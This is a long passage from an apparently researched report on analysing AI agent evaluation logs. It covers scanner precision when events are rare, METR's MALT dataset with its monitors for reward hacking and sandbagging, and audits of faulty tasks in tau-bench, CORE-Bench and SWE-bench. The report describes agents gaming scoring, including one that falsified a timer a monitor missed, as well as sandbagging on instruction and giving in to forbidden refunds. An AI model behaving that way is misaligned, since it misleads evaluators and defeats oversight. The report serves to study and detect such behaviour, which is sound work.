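Refusals can be common, but other events that evaluators look for are rare. Suppose a scanner searches 10,000 logs for cheating, and 0.3% of the logs contain it, a figure that comes from real searches described later. The scanner has a recall of 95% and raises a false alarm on 1% of the clean logs. These are its expected results:

| | Cheating | No cheating | Total |
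|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 28.5 | 99.7 | 128.2 |
| Not flagged | 1.5 | 9,870.3 | 9,871.8 |
| Total | 30 | 9,970 | 10,000 |

The precision is 28.5/128.2, or about 22%. Nearly four out of five flags are wrong, although the scanner classifies almost 99% of all logs correctly. There are so many clean logs that 1% of them outnumber all the real cases. In general, if *p* is the share of logs with the event, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate:

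precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If half the logs contained cheating, the same scanner would have a precision of 99% and an F1 of 0.97. When only 0.3% of logs contain cheating, its F1 is 0.36. We therefore can't use a high F1 on a validation set with many positive cases to predict how the scanner will perform on logs where the event is rare.

The scanner's low precision matters more if nobody checks the flags. A person who reads all 128 flagged logs will find almost every case of cheating without having to read the other nearly 9,900. But if someone publishes the scanner's count unchecked, the reported rate of cheating will be 1.3%, more than four times the true rate. To reach 90% precision without human checks, the scanner could wrongly flag only about one clean log in 3,150. Confirming a rate that low would require testing the scanner on more than 9,000 hand-labelled clean logs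 without a false alarm.

Missed cases are harder to measure. Dubois and colleagues advise researchers to read a sample of unflagged logs as well, since reading only the flagged ones cannot reveal a miss. This works well for common events, but a random sample with no misses is weak evidence that the scanner catches rare ones. In the example, the 9,872 unflagged logs contain between one and two cases of cheating, and a random sample of 300 would probably contain none. Even if the scanner had a recall of only 50%, leaving 15 cases among the unflagged logs, a random sample of 300 would have a 63% chance of containing none of them.

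Researchers have better ways to look for misses. They can first run a deliberately broad scanner, such as one that flags any internet use when the target is cheating by internet search, and then read what it flags. They can also run several methods side by side and read the logs on which they disagree, or test the scanner on constructed transcripts that contain the event. However, different scanners, including broad ones, can miss the same cases, and constructed cases may be easier to detect than real ones.

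Which errors a scanner should minimise depends on its purpose. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a search for coding agents that delete a database. A safety analysis may need only a few confirmed incidents, and a person can quickly dismiss false alarms, so the scanner should miss as few incidents as possible. An analysis of how an event affects success needs to control both false alarms and missed events, or its estimate will be biased.

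### METR's dataset of labelled transcripts

METR had been using language models to search its evaluations for cheating and deliberate underperformance, but it lacked labelled examples to measure how well this worked. In October 2025 it released MALT, short for Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts. The full dataset has 10,919 transcripts from 21 models on 403 software and research tasks. METR published the 7,179 transcripts whose tasks were already public and held back the rest to keep their tasks from leaking.

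METR found few natural examples of bad behaviour. In 103 transcripts, models ignored a task's rules or tried to get around them, which METR calls generalized reward hacking. In 32, models gave up despite having ample resources left. METR found these transcripts through odd scores, keyword searches and automated classification, followed by human review. In another 1,505 transcripts, METR had instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag, meaning to underperform on purpose, in various ways without being caught. Claude's reasoning often included mentions of these instructions, so METR had another model edit them out.

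The dataset also has 1,014 transcripts that people confirmed as benign and 8,229 that METR presumes to be benign. METR estimates that 6% of the presumed-benign transcripts are mislabelled, which would be about 490, more than all the natural examples of bad behaviour together. METR tested its scanners, which it calls monitors, only on transcripts that people had reviewed.

Each monitor read a transcript in pieces, with the first five messages repeated before each piece to keep the task in context, and gave a score from 0 to 10. METR measured how well the scores separated bad runs from benign ones. Its main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen bad run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign run, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The best monitors reached 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging.

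METR estimates that it has time to handle a false-alarm rate of about 5% during an evaluation. At that rate, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. A monitor with the 87% detection rate would find about 26 of the 30 cases in the earlier example of 10,000 logs, but it would also raise nearly 500 false alarms, for a precision of 5%. METR's monitors are therefore useful for choosing which runs people should read, but their flags alone aren't enough to count rare behaviour.

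Some of the misses were surprising. In one run, the agent had to make a program faster. It replaced the clock so that the scoring code would measure only a thousandth of the elapsed time, and it explained this in a code comment. The monitor, which used OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the run a score of 0 and wrote that the agent had made valid improvements without mocking timers. By other means, METR also found a few obvious cases of reward hacking that its monitors had missed. The monitors rarely gave scores between 0 and 10, so the scores were a poor guide to which cases were doubtful.

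The figures for sandbagging are weaker evidence, because METR found no natural examples of most kinds of sandbagging, including the most severe. The monitors mostly caught a model that had been told to sandbag and did so, and METR says these examples are often obvious. A model that skilfully imitates a weaker one may leave no sign in any single transcript. The monitors also detected less sandbagging when METR hid the agent's reasoning from them. Hiding the reasoning made little difference to detecting reward hacking, probably because the hack has to appear in the code, but METR had few reward-hacking runs with visible reasoning.

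In its main results, METR compared each behaviour only with benign runs. When it added runs with other kinds of bad behaviour, the monitors did worse because they confused sandbagging with reward hacking. Someone who reads every flagged run will still find a real problem in these cases, but an automatic count of each behaviour would be wrong. METR put little effort into improving its prompts and expects better prompts and more capable models to help. All these figures come from 2025 models, so they may understate what current scanners can do.

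A scanner's accuracy depends heavily on the event it is meant to detect, as the near-perfect score for refusals on Cybench shows when compared with METR's results. Most refusals are visible in what the agent writes or fails to do, while recognising reward hacking requires understanding both the task's rules and the code.

### Inspect Scout and Transect

Dubois and colleagues built their scanner with Inspect Scout, an open-source library. According to Meridian Labs' documentation for the library, users can write a scanner as a text pattern or as a question for a language model, and run it on thousands of transcripts in parallel. The library reads logs from Inspect and several other systems, including the coding agent Claude Code. It can attach message citations to a result. It can also compare the scanner's labels with a human-labelled set during the scan, which makes it easy to revalidate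 the scanner after a model change.

UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* lists ready-made scanners for refusals, signs that a model has detected that it is being tested, and calls to unavailable tools. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, says the center contributed practices to the seven-step paper and worked with the developers of the Inspect Scout library on its design.

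An evaluator using the tool still has to make vague questions precise. In one example from the documentation, a model checks for a misconfigured environment that prevented the agent from completing its task. The question is short and easy to run, but it doesn't define "misconfigured", and the transcript may not reveal why the agent failed. The evaluator would need to write a rubric and validate the answers.

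In autumn 2026, AISI introduced Transect, another open-source tool. AISI describes it as helping evaluators follow an agent's work, decide what to investigate closely and check their interpretation against the transcript. Transect seems aimed more at helping a person understand what happened during a long run, while Inspect Scout is mainly useful for answering the same question about many transcripts.

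### Does a model reader only move the problem?

Kirgis and colleagues consider an objection to this approach. Researchers read logs because they don't fully trust the score, but they rely on a language model and a complicated rubric to do it. That model can be wrong too, so its judgments also need checking, as does whatever checks them, and so on without end. The reading is also expensive. A transcript can be a million tokens long, and refining a rubric means having a strong model read the transcript several times. A researcher with a fixed budget might learn more from extra runs or tasks.

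They reply that log analysis doesn't have to be perfect to be worthwhile. A model that is unreliable as an agent can still analyse logs competently, because checking a fixed stretch of text for one behaviour is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps.

The reply is only partly convincing about reliability. The evidence supports it for refusals, but o4-mini missed a falsified clock even though the agent had explained the clock's purpose in a comment. On an airline customer-service test, about three in ten flags from Kirgis and colleagues' own model judges were wrong. Reading a transcript is probably easier than acting, but not always easy enough for a model to do it reliably. Results from short transcripts also may not carry over to runs with thousands of steps, since Dubois and colleagues list the effect of transcript length on scanner reliability as an open question.

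The regress is less of a problem, because a person can do the final check. If the scanner cites the message in which an agent refused, a reader can look at that message without trusting the scanner. Human labels on a random sample also let researchers estimate the scanner's error rate without relying on the scanner. People make mistakes too, but if several of them label the same transcripts independently, researchers can measure how often they disagree. Human checking doesn't work for behaviour that people can't recognise in a transcript, such as skilful sandbagging. It also doesn't help when researchers skip it and publish the scanner's counts.

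Reading a long run carefully once should usually cost much less than running the agent again. Suppose an agent takes 500 steps, each of which adds 1,000 tokens to its context. The model processes the whole context at every step, which adds up to about 125 million tokens over the run. The finished transcript has 500,000 tokens, so a scanner could read it five times and process only 2.5 million tokens, 2% of what the agent processed. The saving in money is smaller than the saving in tokens, because model providers often charge less for text that a model has recently processed.

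The scanner's design can change the cost. AISI's 2025 scanner needed a separate pass for each statement. At about £30 for 90 runs, checking one statement in all 6,390 transcripts would have cost about £2,100, and checking 20 would have cost more than £40,000. A text search costs almost nothing, so it makes sense to use one for events with fixed wording and a model for the rest.

Extra runs also can't replace reading the logs. If an agent passes half the time, going from 400 to 800 independent runs reduces the standard error from 2.5 to about 1.8 percentage points. But if the container lacks a program that the tasks need, all 800 runs will lack it, and the score will be just as wrong but look more certain. No number of runs in the old InterCode container would have revealed the gain that Transluce got by repairing it. So Kirgis and colleagues are probably right that closely reading a small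 set of logs is more useful than additional runs, at least until the reader has found the main faults. Once the same few problems keep turning up, adding tasks may help more than reading more logs.

Human time is the scarcer resource. *From Scores to Process Evidence*, a keynote abstract from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, says transcripts of long evaluations are too large for experts to review consistently. It proposes that experts first define the claim and the rubric, and that scanners then pick out key decisions and link them to their source in the transcript. People then have less to read, but they still have to judge the flagged passages and sample the unflagged ones. METR set its limit of about 5% for false alarms based on how many runs its staff had time to review.

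## Faulty tasks and answer keys: τ-bench Airline

A wrong answer key is harder to spot in a log than a missing program, which leaves an error message, or a refusal, which is usually easy to recognise. The agent acts correctly and every tool works, but the grader still marks the run as failed. Someone has to compare the agent's actions with the task's rules to find the fault. Kirgis and colleagues did this for τ-bench Airline, a customer-service test with 50 tasks, and concluded that half of the tasks were faulty.

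### A customer, a database and a policy

Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, released τ-bench (also written TAU-bench) in June 2024. The agent being tested talks to a customer played by a second language model. The second model's instructions describe who the customer is, what they want and what else they would accept. The agent sees the customer's messages but not these instructions. It has a written policy and tools for looking up and changing reservations in a simulated database.

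In one conversation, a customer wants to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles or, if that isn't possible, to cancel and rebook. The agent looks up the reservation and finds a basic economy ticket. Under the policy, basic economy tickets can't be changed, but customers can cancel them within 24 hours of booking. The simulated time is 15:00 on 15 May 2024, and the ticket was booked at 18:00 the day before, so the agent should decline the change, cancel the ticket and book a new one.

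Each task has an answer key listing the actions a correct agent would take. The grader compares the database the agent leaves behind with the one the key's actions produce. On some tasks, it also checks that the agent told the customer a required fact, such as a total price. The agent can look things up in any order and phrase its messages as it likes, but if it books the wrong passenger or charges the wrong card, the run fails because the two databases differ.

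### Pass^5, a measure of reliability

An airline needs an agent that handles the same request correctly every time. The usual score on τ-bench is therefore pass^*k*, the chance that *k* independent attempts at a task all succeed, averaged over the tasks. Kirgis and colleagues use pass^5. An agent that passes a task 90% of the time has a 59% chance of passing it five times in a row, and an agent that passes it 50% of the time has a 3% chance.

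Researchers estimate pass^*k* from a limited number of runs. If there are *T* tasks, and the agent passed *c* of its *n* runs on a given task, the estimate is:

pass^*k* = (1/*T*) × the sum over all tasks of C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, and it is zero if *b* is larger than *a*. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only passes. Here is an invented example with three tasks and eight runs on each:

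| Task | Passes in 8 runs | Groups of five with only passes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 56 of 56 | 1 |
| B | 7 | 21 of 56 | 0.375 |
| C | 4 | 0 of 56 | 0 |

The agent passed 19 of its 24 runs, or 79%, but its pass^5 is only 1.375/3, or 46%.

The audit seems to have used exactly five runs per task, in which case pass^5 is the share of tasks that an agent passed in all five runs. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page of the university's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, gives the accuracy of 13 agents on the 50 tasks, and 12 of the 13 figures are whole multiples of 0.4%, as they would be with 250 runs, five for each task. The average accuracy is about 44%. If these are the audit's 13 agents, which seems likely, that is more than twice their average pass^5 of 20.8%.

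Pass^5 is also very sensitive to faults that appear only in some runs. If the simulated customer strays from its instructions in 20% of runs, and those runs fail whatever the agent does, a flawless agent would have a pass^5 of 33% on that task.

### How the audit found faulty tasks

The audit covered 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all run in a simple scaffold from Sierra. Kirgis and colleagues first searched the logs for tasks with a success rate under 5% across all agents, and for tasks that more capable agents failed relatively more often.

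The second pattern is the better clue. A low success rate may only mean that a task is hard, but strong models usually do better than weak ones, even on hard tasks. If the answer key contains an action that the policy forbids, an agent can pass only by breaking the policy, so models that follow the policy more carefully will fail more often.

The researchers used these patterns to write a rubric with five steps:

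1. Check that the grader marked the run as failed. If not, stop.
2. Check whether the agent followed the written policy. A clear violation ends the review, but where the policy is ambiguous, the agent gets the benefit of the doubt.
3. Check whether the agent did what the customer asked, within reason.
4. Look for a fault in the task. The key may conflict with the policy or with what the tools return, or the request may have several reasonable readings of which the key accepts only one.
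5. Label the task as faulty only if the run passed all these checks and the fault is the best explanation for the failure.

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 applied the rubric using Docent and had to cite evidence from the transcript. The researchers then checked every task by hand. (The paper is inconsistent about whether the models knew the grade. Its main text says they didn't, but the first step requires it, and the appendix says they received failed runs.)

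The rubric covers only failed runs, so it can't detect undeserved passes. This matters most where the key conflicts with the policy, because an agent that gives in to a customer's demand for a forbidden refund may match the key. On 13 of the tasks that Kirgis and colleagues judged sound, the simulated customer is instructed to push for something the policy forbids. GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to give in on those tasks, although the two had roughly the same pass^5. On tasks with faulty keys, giving in more often could get a model extra passes.

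### One task of each kind

Nine of the 25 faulty tasks had an answer key that conflicted with the policy. Five of these keys included a cancellation, three included a compensation certificate, and one included a change to a flight's destination.

Cuadron, Yu and colleagues at Amazon (2025), who audited the same benchmark separately, describe a certificate task of this kind in *SABER*. A customer complains about a delayed flight. Under the policy, the agent may issue a certificate for a delay only after changing or cancelling the reservation, and this customer wants to do neither. The answer key nevertheless includes a $150 certificate. An agent that checks the reservation, confirms the delay and declines to issue a certificate has followed the policy, but it fails because its database doesn't match the key.

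Eight tasks had ambiguous instructions. In task 11, the customer doesn't want a travel certificate to be "wasted", but the instructions don't define the word. It could mean using the certificate on this booking or saving it for a ticket that costs at least as much as the certificate is worth. The agent would pay differently in each case, so an answer key with one fixed payment marks one reading as wrong.

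This group also includes mistakes by the model that plays the customer. In one task it confuses the direction of a flight, and in another it cancels a reservation instead of requesting a certificate. An agent that follows this customer's instructions leaves the database in the wrong state. The same task may work properly in another run.

The remaining eight tasks had database or grading errors. In task 9, the customer wants to pay with several certificates, but the policy allows only one per reservation, so the agent has to cancel the booking and make separate ones for the passengers. According to Cuadron and colleagues, the answer key has seats booked for Aarav Sanchez and Evelyn Wilson, but the customer's instructions name Raj Sanchez and Liam Wilson, so an agent that books the right people fails. The answer keys for two other tasks require cancelling reservations whose dates have already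 passed on the simulated clock. In a few tasks the key was right, but the grader rejected correct actions because of a type error in the data.

### Why the score doubled

When Kirgis and colleagues excluded the 25 faulty tasks, average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. They conclude that the original test understated the agents' capability by about half.

The two halves of the benchmark are the same size, so the average score on the 25 excluded tasks must have been 2 × 20.8 − 40.0, or about 1.6%. This means that agents reliably solved an average of about 0.4 of those tasks each.

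Agents sometimes passed the excluded tasks, but hardly ever five times in a row. Princeton HAL lists 24 of the 50 tasks as having known issues, and the best agent on its page has an accuracy of 58.8% on all 50, or 29.4 tasks. Even if that agent passed every run on the 26 sound tasks, the other 3.4 must have come from the 24 faulty ones, so its pass rate on those was at least 14%. An agent that passes a faulty task 40% of the time would pass it five times in a row (pass^5) only about 1% of the time.

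Removing any 25 tasks with equally low scores would have raised the average just as much, even if nothing had been wrong with them, so the doubling isn't evidence that the tasks were faulty. Removing half the tasks from a test can at most double the average, which happens if every removed task had a score of zero. Here the maximum was 41.6%, and the actual result was 40.0%.

The case against each task therefore needs evidence other than its low score, and many of the 25 tasks have it. Anyone can compare the $150 certificate with the policy, or the passenger names in the answer key with those in the instructions, without knowing how any agent performed. The evidence is weaker where it depends on whether a reading of the instructions was reasonable, because a reviewer who knows that nearly every agent failed a task may be quicker to see an ambiguity in it. It would have helped if reviewers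 had examined the high-scoring tasks just as closely, without knowing any task's score. This could also have revealed faulty tasks that agents passed for the wrong reasons.

The Amazon audit partly fills this gap. Cuadron and colleagues say they reviewed every task by hand. Kirgis and colleagues learned of that work only after finishing their own, yet 20 of the 25 tasks on the later list were also on the earlier one. This agreement is much better evidence than the rise in the score.

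Even if all 25 excluded tasks are faulty, the agents' score of 40.0% covers only the other 25. As in the invented example of 100 runs, the logs support only a range for the whole test, from 20% to 70%. Repaired versions of the excluded tasks may well be harder than the rest, because many of them require the agent to refuse a customer's request.

### Repairing the tasks instead of excluding them

Cuadron and colleagues did repair the tasks and run them again. They corrected the keys, added detail to the customers' instructions and tested three models on both versions. Their paper is mainly about SABER, a safeguard that asks for confirmation before an agent changes anything, but they also ran the models without it. These are the average pass rates over three runs of the airline tasks without the safeguard:

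| Model | Original tasks | Repaired tasks | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | +33.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | +20.8 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% | +9.2 |

These gains were measured on all 50 tasks, so they don't come from dropping the hard ones. They differ widely between models. GPT-5 scored lowest of the three on the original tasks, though the differences were small enough to be chance, since each score has a standard error of about four points. On the repaired tasks, GPT-5 scored highest, 20 points ahead of Qwen3-Thinking, a difference the faults had hidden. Repairs to Terminal-Bench, by contrast, left the overall ranking of agents nearly unchanged.

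The benchmark's other original domain, an online shop, provides a rough check. It had fewer wrong answer keys for its size, and the three models gained only 2.6 to 9.0 points after similar repairs. One would expect smaller gains there if the faults were holding the scores down.

It is less clear how much of the gain on the airline tasks comes from removing faults. Cuadron and colleagues extended 31 of the 50 customer instructions, which they judged to lack detail. A customer who gives more precise information is easier to serve, even in a task that already worked, so the repaired test may be easier than its designers intended. Results with only the answer keys corrected would separate the two effects, but nobody has published any.

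Some of the corrections are also open to dispute. In one task, the customer claims that someone at the airline has already approved a cancellation by phone. The original answer key required the agent to look up the reservation and leave it unchanged. Cuadron and colleagues changed the key to require a cancellation. Another reviewer could argue that an agent shouldn't cancel a ticket on the customer's word, and that resisting such claims is part of what the test should measure. Repairing a faulty task requires a decision about the right answer, which evaluators can avoid by excluding the task.

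Repairing a task, unlike excluding it, lets evaluators test a suspected fault by comparing results before and after the fix. The release notes from Terminal-Bench (2026) report the change in pass rate for each of its 28 repaired tasks and state that every task in the new version has been solved. Cuadron and colleagues published the corrections for each task but only overall scores, so readers can't tell which repairs changed the scores.

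### Four audits and four different lists

Kirgis and colleagues compared their manual list of faulty tasks with the Amazon list and with the tasks that each model judge flagged. Precision and recall here are calculated as if the manual list were correct.

| Audit | Tasks flagged | Also on the manual list | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuadron and colleagues | 24 | 20 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
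| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 | 0.73 | 0.96 |

At least one of the two models flagged 39 of the 50 tasks, including all 25 on the manual list. The other 14 were false positives, judged by that list. A reviewer who checked only the flagged tasks would not have skipped any faulty ones and would have had 11 fewer tasks to check.

The recall figures could be too high because the researchers made their manual list after the models had produced theirs, and may have adopted some of the models' flags. Amazon's list is a fairer test because its makers had not seen these flags. Sonnet 4.5 flagged all 24 tasks on Amazon's list and GPT-5 flagged 22, so recall does seem to be high.

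The two manual audits gave the same verdict on 41 of the 50 tasks, or 82%. Kirgis and colleagues flagged exactly half of the tasks, so a random list would agree with theirs on about 50% of them. The actual agreement is about two-thirds of the way from chance to perfect.

Some of the disagreement looks like oversight. Kirgis and colleagues say that tasks 45 and 46 have the same fault, a certificate issued without a change or cancellation, but the Amazon list includes only task 46. A second reader with a checklist would probably have caught the omission.

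In other cases, the auditors had different ideas of what counts as a fault. One of Amazon's 24 corrections only removes flight searches and a calculation from the key. These steps don't change the database, so removing them shouldn't turn any failure into a pass, but the rubric of Kirgis and colleagues covers only faults that explain a failed run. The auditors differed more on unclear instructions. Kirgis and colleagues list eight tasks with this fault, while Cuadron and colleagues found 31 instructions that lacked detail. The 82% agreement is based on Amazon's list of 24 corrected keys. If every underspecified instruction counted as a fault, Amazon's total would be at least 31.

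The two manual audits flagged 25 and 24 tasks as faulty. Both flagged 20 tasks, and at least one flagged 29, so somewhere around 40% to 58% of the benchmark is faulty. A method that biologists use to count wild animals gives a similar result. If the audits were independent, the estimated total is 25 × 24 / 20, or 30 tasks. This also assumes that every flag is correct and that all faults are equally easy to find, and neither is quite true. Wrong flags would make the estimate too high, and subtle faults that both audits tend to miss would make it too low.

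The original benchmark is flawed whichever audit is right, because the auditors agree that 20 of its tasks, or 40%, are faulty. But their disagreement about nine other tasks affects the corrected scores, since with 25 tasks left, each is worth four percentage points. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps 26 tasks, one more than the audit from the same university. An evaluator using such a subset could calculate the scores under both audits' lists and see whether the conclusion changes. If the same model leads under both, the disputed tasks don't matter for that comparison. This check is possible because both audits published their reasons for each task, not just a total.

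### What the maintainers have corrected

Sierra has since corrected the airline tasks, but only in a later version of the benchmark. τ²-Bench, released in June 2025, added a new domain but left the airline tasks unchanged. Six months later, Cuadron and colleagues found that the same errors were still there. Sierra's instructions for the original software, *tau-bench*, now direct users to τ²-Bench for code fixes.

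The task corrections came with τ³-Bench, which Barres, one of the benchmark's developers, dates to 18 March 2026. According to Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* announcement, the new version corrects wrong expected actions, clears up ambiguities and tightens the grading criteria in the airline, retail and telecom domains. Many of the changes came from outside audits, especially Amazon's, and several came from Anthropic, whose models are evaluated on the benchmark.

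The audit by Kirgis and colleagues came out after τ³-Bench but examined the original tasks, so its count of 25 doesn't apply to the new version. Airline scores from 2024 or 2025 also aren't directly comparable with new ones, because a model could score higher on the new version without being better at the job.

Auditors have continued to find errors in τ²-Bench. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (July 2026) describes a customer who asks the agent to cancel two reservations and to give the total cost of any other upcoming flights. Two other reservations remain, at $402 and $306, and the agent correctly answers $708. It also leaves the database as the answer key requires. The run fails because the grader checks the reply for "1628", a total that includes the reservations the customer wanted to cancel.

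## Correct work marked wrong: CORE-Bench, SWE-bench and computer-use tests

On τ-bench, many correct runs failed because the answer key was wrong. A grader can also reject correct work when the key is right, if its check is too strict. The check may allow too narrow a range around a correct number. It may test for details that aren't in the instructions, such as the name of a function. Or it may accept only one of several end states that would satisfy the request. In an invented example, a user asks an agent to silence an app's notifications. The agent mutes them in the system settings, but the grader fails the run because it checks only the settings inside the app.

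### CORE-Bench's zero-width ranges

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce published research. On its hardest level, CORE-Bench Hard, the agent gets a paper's code, data and README file. It has to install the software, run the code and answer questions about the results. There are 45 tasks, and an agent passes a task only if it answers every question correctly.

Some results vary from run to run, so the grader needs a tolerance. According to *CORE-Bench* (2024), the benchmark's makers reproduced each paper three times by hand and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, the range in which a further run should fall 95% of the time. For three runs, the standard formula is:

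mean ± 4.30 × *s* × √(1 + 1/3), or roughly mean ± 5*s*

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the three results. If the runs give 0.871, 0.872 and 0.873, *s* is 0.001 and the grader accepts anything from about 0.867 to 0.877. If all three runs give exactly 0.872, *s* is zero and the grader accepts only 0.872, so an agent fails even if its answer differs only in the tenth decimal place. Only 17 of the benchmark's 181 questions had answers that varied, so the other 164 had no tolerance. This usually did no harm, because the same code usually produces the same number.

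The problem came to light in late 2025, when Nicholas Carlini, a researcher outside the leaderboard team, ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Sayash Kapoor, one of the leaderboard's developers, reports in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025) that the team then found that the grader had penalised tiny floating-point differences and that some questions had more than one valid reading. The team checked Opus 4.5's answers to eight affected tasks by hand and marked them all correct. It also removed one task because its code downloads a dataset from an address that no longer works. The score rose from 78% to 95%.

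Kirgis and colleagues call this a 17% underestimate, which is a difference in percentage points. The leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, gives more exact scores of 77.78% and 95.5%, which correspond to 35 of 45 tasks and 42 of 44. The score therefore rose by 17.7 points, and the original was 18.5% too low in relative terms. Kirgis and colleagues attribute the whole difference to the strict ranges, but Kapoor also mentions the vague questions and the dead link, and doesn't say how many tasks each problem affected.

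By his counts, Opus 4.5 originally failed ten tasks, of which the team changed eight to passes and left two as failures. If those counts are right, Opus 4.5 must have passed the task that was removed, which is odd because nobody can run that paper's code without the dataset. Either the agent got the answer some other way, perhaps from a saved results file, or the post's count of regraded tasks is off by one.

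Kapoor writes that such errors were much less apparent when the benchmark came out and the best agents scored about 20%. To see roughly why, suppose eight tasks reject correct answers and are no harder than the others. An agent able to solve 20% of the tasks would lose 1.6 of them on average, or less than 4 percentage points, while one able to solve 95% would lose 7.6, or about 17 percentage points.

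### How much of the gain came from the scaffold

Opus 4.5 had scored only 42% a week earlier, in the team's own scaffold, CORE-Agent. The whole rise from 42% to 95% therefore combines two changes:

| Scaffold and grading | Score | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent, automatic grading | 42.2% | |
| Claude Code, automatic grading | 77.8% | +35.6 |
| Claude Code, corrected by hand | 95.5% | +17.7 |

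By this count, the scaffold accounts for two-thirds of the rise and the grading for one-third. The split is approximate because the leaderboard has no hand-corrected score for Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent. If the grader also rejected some of CORE-Agent's correct answers, the scaffold made less difference than the table suggests. The 95.5% also isn't comparable with the other scores on the leaderboard, which all come from the automatic grader.

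Which scaffold scores higher also depends on the model. Opus 4.1 scored 51% in CORE-Agent and 42% in Claude Code. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested newer combinations of model and scaffold on CORE-Bench v1.1, a corrected set of 39 tasks. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in CORE-Agent and 89.7% in Claude Code, a gap of only three tasks. With Opus 4.6, CORE-Agent was ahead, at 100% to 92.3%. The tasks had changed since the original Opus 4.5 runs, and the scaffolds may have too, so these results don't show that bad grading caused most of the original gap for that model.

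Correct work can still fail on the corrected tasks. In one run, Opus 4.6 found and fixed a bug that crashed the paper's code and then computed the right value, but the 45-minute time limit expired before the harness collected the answer.

### SWE-bench Verified: tests for details nobody asked for

SWE-bench, a bug-repair benchmark, grades the model's work with tests that the model can't see. The project's developers wrote them to check one particular fix, so the tests can easily reject a different fix that works just as well.

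OpenAI tried to remove such problems in 2024. It had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench problems, three engineers to each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, it published an audit of this set, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. OpenAI had run its o3 model 64 times and picked the 138 problems that o3 didn't solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems, or 82:

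| Fault | Share of the 138 | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require a particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check functions missing from the description | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |

A problem from pylint, a program that checks Python code, has the most common type of fault. The bug report is a request for pylint to read type hints when it draws diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't mentioned in the report. A model that solves the problem but gives the function a different name fails, because the tests crash before they check anything.

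One example of missing functions comes from SymPy, a mathematics library. Its developers fixed three bugs at once and wrote tests for all three, but the SWE-bench task describes only one. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed that bug correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

The 82 problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. The true share of faulty problems could be higher because OpenAI didn't audit the 362 problems that o3 solved consistently. It is probably well below 59.4%, though, because o3 would have been unlikely to solve those problems consistently if their tests rejected most correct fixes. Tests that accept bad fixes are most likely to be among the unaudited problems, since they wouldn't have stopped o3 from passing consistently.

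OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added 6.2 percentage points to its score on the 500-task test. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description doesn't specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. A model that learned the project's history in training, or an agent that looks up the fix during the run, can pass a test that an equally skilled programmer without that information would fail.

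Run logs played a limited part in this audit. OpenAI used the scores from o3's runs to choose which problems to examine, and engineers then judged the problem descriptions and tests. The evidence of how models failed the SymPy task and GPT-5.2's reasoning about Django also came from runs. But anyone can confirm the pylint fault without a log by comparing the bug report with the tests.

### SWE-bench Pro: broken tasks that models still pass

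OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing its 731 public tasks. The audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, used run logs more heavily. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks based on their instructions, the models' attempts and the tests. AI agents that could run the tests and inspect the code then examined each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

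The engineers judged each task's description, tests and reference solution before they looked at the filter's analysis or any transcript. This is a good safeguard, but the filter had already used the logs to choose which tasks they saw. OpenAI reports no review of the 445 tasks the filter didn't flag, and any broken tasks among those would raise the total.

A model can still pass a broken task. The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587. If the engineers are right, only 482 tasks are sound, so at least 105 of the model's passes were on broken tasks. The agents counted fewer broken tasks, which lowers that minimum to 56. Some of these passes may be legitimate, since a model can guess an unstated detail from the surrounding code. Others may come from memory or from tests that check too little. Overly weak tests were the fault engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the tasks, compared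 with 4.1% in the agents' review. Fixing all the broken tasks could therefore raise or lower the scores.

OpenAI has an interest in the results because it reports its own models' scores on both benchmarks. An audit that starts from the problems o3 failed is likely to find faults that excuse those failures. However, OpenAI also published evidence that its own model had memorised answers, and its July audit contradicted its own advice. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an independent check of the whole set, which judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable because of ambiguities or overly narrow tests. That is lower than OpenAI's figure, but it leaves out tests that are too weak. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in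 mid-June.

### Computer-use tests: 150 recorded failures

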